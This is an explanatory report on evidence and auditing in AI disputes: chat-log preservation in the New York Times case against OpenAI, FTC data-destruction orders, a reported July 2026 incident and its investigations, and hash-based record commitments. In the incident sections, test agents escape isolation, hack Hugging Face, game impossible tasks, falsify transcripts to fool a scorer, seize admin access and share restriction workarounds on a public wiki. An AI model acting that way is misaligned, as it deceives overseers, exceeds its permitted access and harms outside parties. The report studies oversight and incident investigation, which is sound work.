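By May, OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether it would preserve those chats. On 13 May 2025, Wang issued an *Order* (Wang, 2025) requiring OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. According to Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to ordinary API customers. It did not affect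 ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. The court lifted most of the obligation on 9 October 2025.

For five months, when people deleted a private chat, OpenAI kept it, even though these users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order came too late to save much of the evidence, because OpenAI had already deleted it in the 17 months since the Times sued.

### How OpenAI drew a sample of 20 million conversations

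In July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, citing the cost of retrieving more, and the publishers accepted this as a first step. OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. Producing the sample therefore took several steps:

1. Select conversations, under an agreed protocol, to represent ChatGPT's output over the two years.
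2. Retrieve them from storage and decompress them.
3. Replace any that OpenAI had deleted or couldn't process.
4. Use software to remove or mask names and other private details.
5. Give the publishers access, with controls to stop them from copying or printing irrelevant conversations.

Before the last step, OpenAI changed its mind about producing the whole sample and proposed to search the conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this, and OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, arguing that disclosing the whole sample was disproportionate to the needs of the case (OpenAI, 2025).

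Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. He found that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. The limit of 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order reduced the risk to privacy. OpenAI complained that Wang had also relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case.

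OpenAI's proposal would have protected many more users, since most of the 20 million conversations probably have nothing to do with newspapers. But the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search, because they couldn't have checked how many copied passages it missed.

OpenAI had already produced a version in December 2025, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang pointed out that this came to over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version on 22 January. The publishers said it still hid some of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search.

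### What missing and redacted conversations do to the count

A sample of 20 million conversations is large enough to measure fairly rare copying. If ChatGPT copies from the publishers' articles in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of that size would contain about 200 such conversations, with a margin of error of roughly 14%. With 120 million conversations, the margin would shrink to about 6%. The larger sample would matter more to a small publisher whose work appears once in ten million conversations, because it could expect two examples in the smaller sample and 12 in the larger one.

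Missing conversations can do more damage. The publishers say that OpenAI replaced about 10% of the selected conversations, including more than a million that it had deleted and another 731,402 that it attributed to a processing error. Replacing them would make no difference if they were just like the others. But if they were five times as likely to contain copied text, the original selection would have included 280 examples of copying, while the sample with replacements would have about 200 and understate the true rate by 29%.

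The deleted chats may have contained more copying than the rest, because someone who uses ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall may be more likely to delete the chat afterwards. The publishers also allege that the replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question, which is one way it can copy an article. The deleted chats could also have contained less copying than the rest, and nobody can check because OpenAI says it can't restore them.

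Redaction affects the count differently because it hides copying that is still in the sample. If software masks one word in 20 at random, a search for exact 50-word matches would miss 92% of the copied 50-word passages, because at least one word in each would be masked. A search that tolerates gaps would find many more, but it would also flag more passages that weren't copied. News articles are especially affected because they contain many names, which privacy software is designed to remove.

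### The 88 million older conversations

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. OpenAI had generated these before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs could therefore show how often the model copied text without the filter. They don't include conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, so the publishers still depend on the 20 million for evidence of copying in those conversations.

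OpenAI had objected that these logs were incomplete and unrepresentative. That is a good reason not to use them to estimate how often ChatGPT copied articles, but they can still prove that it copied a particular one.

In May 2026, OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been on one of the inspection machines since April 2025. The publishers replied that OpenAI had either forgotten this or hidden it while fighting their request for the same data. They also say that OpenAI has no documents explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. The publishers had permission to search the machine but evidently had not recognised the conversations, which were one of the main things they were looking for.

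### The deleted book datasets

Authors are suing OpenAI in the same consolidated litigation, partly over two collections of books the company called Books1 and Books2. OpenAI downloaded them from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and deleted them in 2022, before the authors sued.

A company can usually delete data if it has no reason to expect a lawsuit, so OpenAI's reasons for deleting these files matter. OpenAI first said it was no longer using them, then argued that its reasons were protected by legal privilege. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. The messages might show what worried OpenAI's staff, but an author can't use them to check which edition of her book was in the deleted files. The authors planned a separate motion over the destroyed data, according to the News Plaintiffs' filing.

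### Deleted logs and undisclosed search tools

In a July 2026 motion, the publishers accuse OpenAI of destroying billions of ChatGPT conversations and misleading the court about its ability to search the rest. They say that on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, OpenAI made tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them. They also say it destroyed nearly all its API logs and kept deleting ChatGPT conversations after Wang's May 2025 order.

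The motion often mentions deletion and compression together, but only deletion stops logs from providing evidence. OpenAI took the sample of 20 million from compressed storage, so compressed logs can still be used if someone pays to retrieve them. API customers may have kept copies of their own exchanges, but the publishers would have to find those customers and get the logs from each of them.

OpenAI also said that it had no possession, custody or control of ChatGPT Enterprise logs. It runs that service, so it probably has some practical power over the data, but it treats the logs as belonging to its customers. If a court accepted this argument, the publishers would have to seek the logs from thousands of businesses separately.

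The publishers allege that OpenAI used an internal programme called Project Giraffe to search training data for their articles, remove personal details from ChatGPT conversations and test how often the model reproduced protected text. In May 2025, OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, had sworn that its infrastructure could not search a large set of logs for specific content. After a second deposition in April 2026, the publishers said Monaco had admitted that it could.

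Wang had ordered that second deposition because she found that Monaco was "not sufficiently or properly prepared" for the first and that objections during the questioning had obstructed it, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). This supports the complaint that OpenAI was slow to give straight answers, but it is not a finding that OpenAI lied.

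OpenAI had told the court that Giraffe was designed to answer a different question. A company might also be able to search 78 million prepared conversations but not the tens of billions in its archive. Monaco's statement is still hard to reconcile with the publishers' account, because 78 million conversations is a large set. Outsiders can't easily judge this because the public version of the motion redacts much of the testimony.

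If the publishers are right, the concealment also left users with less privacy. The publishers had asked OpenAI to search each month's logs for their articles before deleting or compressing them. With a working search tool, the court might have been able to order OpenAI to keep only the matching conversations, instead of everyone's deleted chats.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. They also want the court to treat as established that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" copying, and to tell the jury so. Such an order could be a fair penalty, but it would not reveal how often ChatGPT copied anything, so an auditor would be wrong to cite it as a measurement.

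OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In August, it told the court that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It also called the disputed conduct routine for a hard-fought lawsuit, Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reported.

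OpenAI, in turn, accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its staff's use of OpenAI's models. On 6 October 2026, the court granted OpenAI's motion to strike a study that the plaintiffs had cited without disclosing that their lawyers had funded it, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. No ruling on the July sanctions motion had been reported by early December. Rijo (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that the court also still had to decide whether training on the articles was fair use.

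Most people, including the customer with the burst pipe, could not afford to get evidence this way. The Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate case against Perplexity, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

### A neutral statistician for Udio's logs

Sony Music is suing Udio, whose AI generates songs from written prompts, for copyright infringement. On 1 December 2026, a New York judge gave Udio until 18 December to produce a sample of its prompts and outputs. Sony and Udio had hired a neutral statistician to help them agree on a representative sample, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026).

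A statistician could avoid some of the trouble over OpenAI's sample by selecting conversations at random from a full list and setting rules for replacing missing ones before anyone sees the contents. They could also record how many are missing from each month, so that both sides know where the sample is weakest. The public documents don't show whether Udio's statistician is doing any of this, how large the sample will be or whether it will include account details.

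A statistician can sample only the logs that still exist, and has to rely on Udio to list them. The arrangement has also been slow. Sony and Udio's request to move the 20 November deadline was their second for more time on the log sample alone, and the court had already granted ten earlier extension requests in the case.

### The crash data that Tesla said it didn't have

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an outside expert recovered evidence of a record Tesla said it couldn't find. In 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

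The victims' lawyers wanted the data, including video, that the car had recorded around the time of the crash, but Tesla said it didn't have it. The lawyers hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who examined a copy of the data from the car's computer. He found that the car had sent a file to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its local copy. Tesla then found the file on its servers. It said it had made a mistake and had not tried to hide anything.

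The file helped the lawyers show the jury what the car had detected before the crash. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million.

The lawyers succeeded because the car was outside Tesla's control and its computer still held traces of the upload. A ChatGPT user might have a screenshot or an exported chat, but the records of which model answered and what the filters did are on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI said it had no such record, an outside expert would have nothing comparable to examine.

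### When the remedy is destruction

Courts and regulators sometimes require a company to destroy data it shouldn't have, along with anything built from it. The FTC has done this several times, because a company that deleted only the improperly obtained data would still benefit from a model trained on it.

| Case | What the company had to destroy | What an auditor could no longer check |
|---|---|---|
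| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Data from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it | How well its personality predictions worked |
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos from deactivated accounts, face data collected without consent, and models built from users' photos | Whether its face recognition made more mistakes with some groups |
| WW International (2022) | Data collected from children without proper parental consent, and algorithms derived from it | How the children's data affected its weight-loss app |
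| Rite Aid (2023) | Images from its face-recognition system and algorithms built from them | How often the system mistook innocent shoppers for suspected thieves |

The FTC investigated before it imposed these orders, so it may still have some of the evidence in its files. Everalbum also had to confirm the destruction under oath, but a sworn statement only shows that the company says it complied. To check whether a model with a new name was built from the old one, an investigator would want a copy or at least a hash of the original.

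In a 2025 settlement with a group of authors, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The settlement does not require it to destroy Claude. Any legal duty to preserve the files overrides the duty to destroy them, so another lawsuit could delay the deletion.

The public list of about 480,000 works covered by the settlement will still show that those titles were in the pirated collections. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, including duplicates and books that didn't qualify for payment. Once the files are gone, an author whose book isn't on the list will find it much harder to prove that Anthropic had a copy, and no one will be able to compare the exact text of a pirated edition with a model's output.

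The Times also asked in its 2023 complaint for OpenAI to destroy AI models and training data that include the newspaper's work, according to CJR's *The Times sued OpenAI. OpenAI says that isn’t the whole story* (2024). If the court agreed, it would have to consider the authors and other publishers who are still suing, because they may need the same models and data to prove their own claims.

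## Outside investigators inside the company: the Hugging Face incident and after

The New York Times had to sue OpenAI and wait months before its lawyers could search the training data. A company can give outsiders access to its records much sooner if it does so voluntarily, but it also sets the terms. In July 2026, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation eight days after disclosing that its AI agents had hacked another company.

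### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, and had tried to isolate the test from the internet. Agents in the test got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, the AI model host. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, as the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general pointed out in a letter to OpenAI.

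METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, to investigate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, joined them. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. OpenAI published its own report the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

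The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Hugging Face's records could show what the agents did to its servers, but only OpenAI had the transcripts of their reasoning.

### The terms of the visit

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

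1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

All seven are about the agents and the test. The two sides agreed to leave out how well OpenAI handled the incident. According to OpenAI's report, a security tool alerted staff to unusual activity on 27 June, and they traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. That was two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and within the period under investigation, but the investigators had no mandate to examine the decision.

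OpenAI defined that period as 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later. Agents had been using similar message boards since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators couldn't look into either.

The day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for broader investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. The investigators would ask what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. But the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it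 was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems. They had to request datasets, and OpenAI's staff decided how to assemble them. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions, which helped, but the investigators still had to know which records to ask for.

The investigators also couldn't use the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but couldn't rerun the test with different instructions to see whether the agents behaved differently. Encrypting a model doesn't destroy it, so a later investigator might still be able to run this one if OpenAI agreed or a court ordered OpenAI to allow it.

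In other ways, the access was generous. The transcripts included the agents' full reasoning, not just summaries. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators about $400,000 worth of free model usage. It also raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without this, they could not have analysed so much material in six days.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. At the top of the report, METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the text. OpenAI had agreed in advance that the investigators could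 describe the terms of their access, so readers at least know what kind of restrictions applied.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice.

| Visit | Evidence | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board; later, about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Too uncertain about what was missing to draw confident conclusions |
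| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study them | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | A broader set that brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts | Who wrote and read which messages, how the large projects developed, and that some agents had falsified records |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. This was a sensible way to find the attack quickly, but it could easily miss how the attack began, because agents might have spent days on the message board before any of them mentioned Hugging Face.

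The investigators suspected that they were missing a lot. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace them to the agents that had written them. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. Because the sample was small, this result is consistent with a traceable share anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them, which narrows the range to roughly 20% to 30%. Allowing for agents that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity.

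For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board between 7 and 13 July. Someone else could repeat the search and get the same set. The investigators had suggested something similar on 3 August, but OpenAI said that assembling everything they wanted would take much longer. The investigators had been willing to publish with the smaller set as long as they could explain its limits.

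With the fuller set, they could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them. This let them correct some basic mistakes. They had thought "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent, one of the main organisers.

The later results were better partly because the investigators had more data, but also because they searched more than once. They found the falsified records on the third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them. If the records were as common in the first 285 transcripts as in the full set, about 20 of those transcripts would have contained them. Investigators may need several attempts with the same data, so on a short visit they can miss things even if the company hands over everything on the first day.

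### What a sample of 100 messages can show

On the last visit, the investigators tested the larger set with another 100 random messages from the board, excluding messages that were pieces of files. An AI system then searched all the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each message. It found the exact action for 93 messages, a probable author for six, and no author for the remaining one.

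METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The best estimate from the sample is 99%, but chance could have made the sample look better than the full set. Suppose the transcripts lack the authors of a share *m* of all messages. The probability that a sample of 100 contains no more than one of those messages is:

(1 − *m*)^100 + 100*m*(1 − *m*)^99

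This falls to 5% when *m* is about 4.7%. The investigators could therefore be 95% confident that they had found who wrote at least 95.3% of the messages, just over 95%. Even if they had found every author, 100 messages could only have shown that no more than about 3% were missing.

Even when the author of a message is known, the transcript may not include the moment when it wrote the message. The search did not find that moment for seven of the 100 messages. The same method gives an upper limit of about 13% for the share of such messages. METR's estimate that it had "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board is reasonable, but the true figure could be as low as 87%.

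Even a small gap in the transcripts could leave out something important. The board had about 63,000 messages that were not files, and 4.7% of that is nearly 3,000. If 60 of the 63,000 concerned a separate plot by agents whose transcripts were missing, a random sample of 100 would include none of the 60 about 90% of the time. A sample of 1,000 messages with ten missing authors would lower the upper limit from 4.7% to about 1.7%, but investigators would do better to search directly for a rare plot.

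The check also could not detect agents that never wrote on the board, or messages that agents sent elsewhere. Some agents shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned messages on the software that hosted it. METR found this consistent with its evidence but did not check it carefully. An AI system did the tracing, so the calculation is reliable only if that system matched the messages correctly.

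### Missing times and falsified records

The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, then estimated the times of the actions in between.

To test this, they hid one known time and predicted it from the others. In about 139,000 tests, half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the actual time and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and are easier to predict than times in the gaps. Errors matter most when investigators want to know who started something. For example, METR couldn't be certain which agents falsified records first.

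Parts of many transcripts were also missing. Sometimes an agent's working environment reset and wiped its recent history. The investigators estimate that these resets removed 3% to 4% of the activity. Other transcripts seem to end early, and METR doesn't know how many.

At least 96 transcripts, or just over 7%, contained falsified records of the agents' tool use. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and they falsified the records to fool it.

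All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. A more careful falsification might leave no trace, so finding only obvious cases is weak evidence that there were no others. METR argues that if agents had progressed to serious concealment, it would have expected to see some cases of intermediate difficulty. This is a good argument, but it depends on how well the search worked, and the search missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had falsified records. The true number is probably higher than 96.

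The message board may not be intact either. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but saw none succeed. But by 19 July agents had administrator access to the systems that hosted the board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. The investigators had no transcripts from those last days. They think it unlikely that agents changed much, but can't rule it out.

Audits usually guard against a company changing its records. Here, the agents under investigation could have changed the records themselves, even if OpenAI was honest. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, but it couldn't promise that they were accurate. A tamper-evident log that the agents couldn't access would have made the transcripts' accuracy easier to check.

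### When AI has to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, which had run about 5% of the attacking agents.

GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. They were slow to notice some of its mistakes, such as a chart that left out a large amount of data. It also tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

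In their letter, the attorneys general wrote that the agents wanted to steal an answer key, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. METR based this partly on an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time. The analysis found that 97 were interested in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or in other agents' attempts at the tasks. It rated the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and the solutions or other attempts as the main motive for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. There is good evidence that the agents wanted to cheat, but weaker evidence that they preferred one way of cheating.

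The investigators also had to leave the evidence at OpenAI. When they wrote up some of the examples at home, they could no longer check details, such as whether one agent had carried out a risky experiment. OpenAI still had the transcript, but the public can't read it, and another researcher would need a new invitation to check METR's work.

### How independent was the investigation?

Some readers argued against calling the report independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed to only a few questions, withheld the main model and kept the right to redact. OpenAI could also decline to invite METR back after the next incident, so METR had a reason not to upset the company. These critics wanted something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and thought the law might have to require it.

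METR acknowledged in the report that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It said these concerns affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions. It also said that OpenAI had been very forthcoming.

This is unusually candid, and it means that the critics' concern is more than theoretical. Readers can't tell which sentences would have been different if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill. But the report also includes much that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out, including the shortage of evidence in the first two visits and the questions nobody had permission to answer. It would be a mistake to dismiss the findings or to treat them as an overall verdict on OpenAI.

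Without an invitation, there would probably have been no outside investigation in July 2026. As Platformer pointed out, no US rule required OpenAI to publish this level of detail. An inquiry by invitation is most useful when a company wants to understand what went wrong, but a company with something serious to hide can choose not to invite anyone.

### Records that OpenAI did not hold

Hugging Face, the victim of the incident, held some of the best evidence about it. The company found more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, according to the attorneys general's letter, which cites Hugging Face's technical report. Hugging Face's logs are especially valuable because an agent could not alter them by falsifying its own transcript. They can also confirm parts of OpenAI's evidence. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts METR read support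 this.

The agents also used accounts on other services, which may have logs that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face has. An investigator who wanted a complete record would have to ask each of them for its logs.

Outsiders found another incident without OpenAI's help. In August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a researcher and former trader, searched the internet for signs of unauthorised activity by AI agents. On DseWiki, a German-language website for programmers, they found more than 15,000 edits in which agents swapped ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. The activity dated back to May, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*, which cites Reuters. OpenAI had known about it for weeks but had not disclosed it.

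The researchers traced the edits to OpenAI partly from the accounts' names, about half of which suggested a link to the company. Public server logs also showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft Azure, which OpenAI uses. This evidence is circumstantial, since anyone can choose a name and many companies use Azure. An investigator would need OpenAI's logs to find out which models made the edits and what their instructions were. But the public records did show that something had happened, and OpenAI could not have deleted them.

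### What the attorneys general demanded

The attorneys general sent their letter on 3 August, between METR's first and second visits. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including materials about:

- the intrusion and how OpenAI discovered it
- the unreleased model
- OpenAI's internal investigation and public statements
- earlier unauthorised intrusions by its models
- notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself
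- complaints or recommendations about safeguards in testing

The letter is not a court order, but it warns that OpenAI could face penalties in a later lawsuit if it failed to preserve these materials. The letter would also make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had no reason to expect a lawsuit.

Alabama then demanded the records themselves, announcing a subpoena to OpenAI in a press release on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) covers records in OpenAI's possession, custody or control, wherever they are. If OpenAI no longer has a document, it must describe it and explain where it went. If someone destroyed the document, OpenAI must identify that person and give the date, method and reason.

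The subpoena goes well beyond METR's seven questions. It requests all materials about the main model, along with information on what safety measures OpenAI had in place, who had raised concerns about testing, and what other intrusions its models had carried out. OpenAI can redact legally privileged material but has to explain each claim of privilege, whereas with METR it could redact anything that was not public.

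California opened its own investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI about the security of its models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the subpoena as part of an inquiry into the hacking risks of OpenAI's models that goes beyond the attack on Hugging Face.

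These states can compel OpenAI to hand over records that METR could only request, but they may find the records harder to understand. METR's three specialists needed $400,000 worth of AI analysis and help from OpenAI's staff to study about one week of activity. A state that obtained the same transcripts would need similar expertise and computing power. It might also keep the evidence confidential, in which case other researchers could learn less from a successful subpoena than from METR's restricted visit.

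### METR's work at Anthropic

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided both redacted and unredacted drafts. Seeing both lets a reviewer judge whether a company is hiding important evidence from the public. However, METR acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

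In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version, and found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's claims about how much AI was speeding up its research. The claims relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR thought the survey had too few responses and poorly designed questions. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claims.

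According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, including the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for faster research. METR also saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version.

METR returned to the subject in November with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. After studying internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up too.

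That reason is plausible, and also convenient for a company with competitors. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR more than readers of the Hugging Face report do. The Hugging Face report includes enough detail for someone to recalculate what the 100-message sample shows, while the Anthropic assessment includes the estimate but omits most of the best evidence for it. A second group of evaluators with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public.

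METR's record at Anthropic weakens the argument that an evaluator who depends on a company's invitation can't criticise it. Besides its objections in May, METR said in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast progress was accelerating. Anthropic had kept giving METR access after the May criticism, but another company might not have.

Anthropic has also had agents escape from their test environments to cheat on tasks, The Decoder reported. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic audited 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, according to The Next Web. An audit of that size is more informative than a few examples, but Anthropic searched the records itself. An outside evaluator could test the result by reading 300 randomly chosen runs in which Anthropic had found no problem. If none contained an incident, the evaluator could be 95% confident that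 Anthropic had missed incidents in no more than about 1% of such runs. That could still be about 1,400 runs, so a serious check would need a larger sample or a search for the most dangerous behaviour.

### Evaluators who stay

Some of the problems with METR's visits to OpenAI arose because METR arrived after the incident and left a few days later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would put outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies and require risk assessments and outside tests.

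An evaluator based permanently at OpenAI would already have known how the company stored its transcripts. METR had to spend much of its second visit finding this out. A permanent evaluator might also have seen the 27 June alert when it arrived, or asked OpenAI to save exact times before they became hard to recover. They could also have looked for a pattern across several incidents instead of reconstructing one.

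Longer visits are already happening. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research had deep access to OpenAI's systems for three weeks of testing and found gaps in how the company monitored its internal agents, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).

Working inside a company doesn't give evaluators custody of its records. If the company can still choose which records they see, delete the rest and redact what they write, permanent evaluators could have much the same problems as visiting ones. They might also become too sympathetic to the people they work beside every day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to Amodei's overall plan on different grounds, calling it "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026).

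A law could deal with some of this by letting evaluators choose their own questions, order the company to keep records, and report to a regulator without the company's approval. It could also move evaluators between companies every year or two, although each would then have to learn a new company's record systems. Who employs evaluators also matters, because one whom OpenAI can dismiss has more to lose from a critical report than one paid by a regulator or an independent fund.

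## Cryptographic proof about records that stay with the company

METR's investigators had to leave OpenAI's transcripts behind, so anyone who rechecks their work will have to trust OpenAI to produce the same files. An investigator in that position could keep a hash of the transcripts, a fingerprint that would reveal nothing about their contents but would show whether OpenAI had changed them.

Several methods use fingerprints to check records that never leave a company's servers. These methods are much better at showing that a record is unchanged than that it is complete.

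### Fingerprints, trees and public logs

Hashes are hard to cheat because nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same one. A company commits to a file in four steps:

1. It adds a long random number, called a salt, to the file.
2. It computes the hash of the two together.
3. It publishes the hash or gives it to someone outside the company.
4. When an auditor asks, it hands over the file and the salt, and the auditor computes the hash again.

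The salt stops outsiders from guessing the contents of a log entry. Without it, if an entry could only be "claim approved" or "claim refused", anyone could hash both and see which one matched the published string.

A busy chatbot may have thousands of conversations a day, and a Merkle tree puts them all under one fingerprint. Suppose the insurer's chatbot has four conversations on 3 March, and the third is the burst-pipe answer. The insurer hashes each conversation, then hashes the results in pairs until only one is left, called the root. It sends the root to several outsiders that evening. In April, it changes "you are covered" to "you may be covered" in its copy of the third conversation. With made-up fingerprints of two characters each, the tree changes like this:

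| What the insurer hashed | Fingerprint on 3 March | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1 | 4a | 4a |
| Conversation 2 | c7 | c7 |
| Conversation 3 | 19 | e2 |
| Conversation 4 | 80 | 80 |
| Fingerprints 1 and 2 | 5d | 5d |
| Fingerprints 3 and 4 | b3 | 06 |
| The last two together (the root) | 71 | fa |

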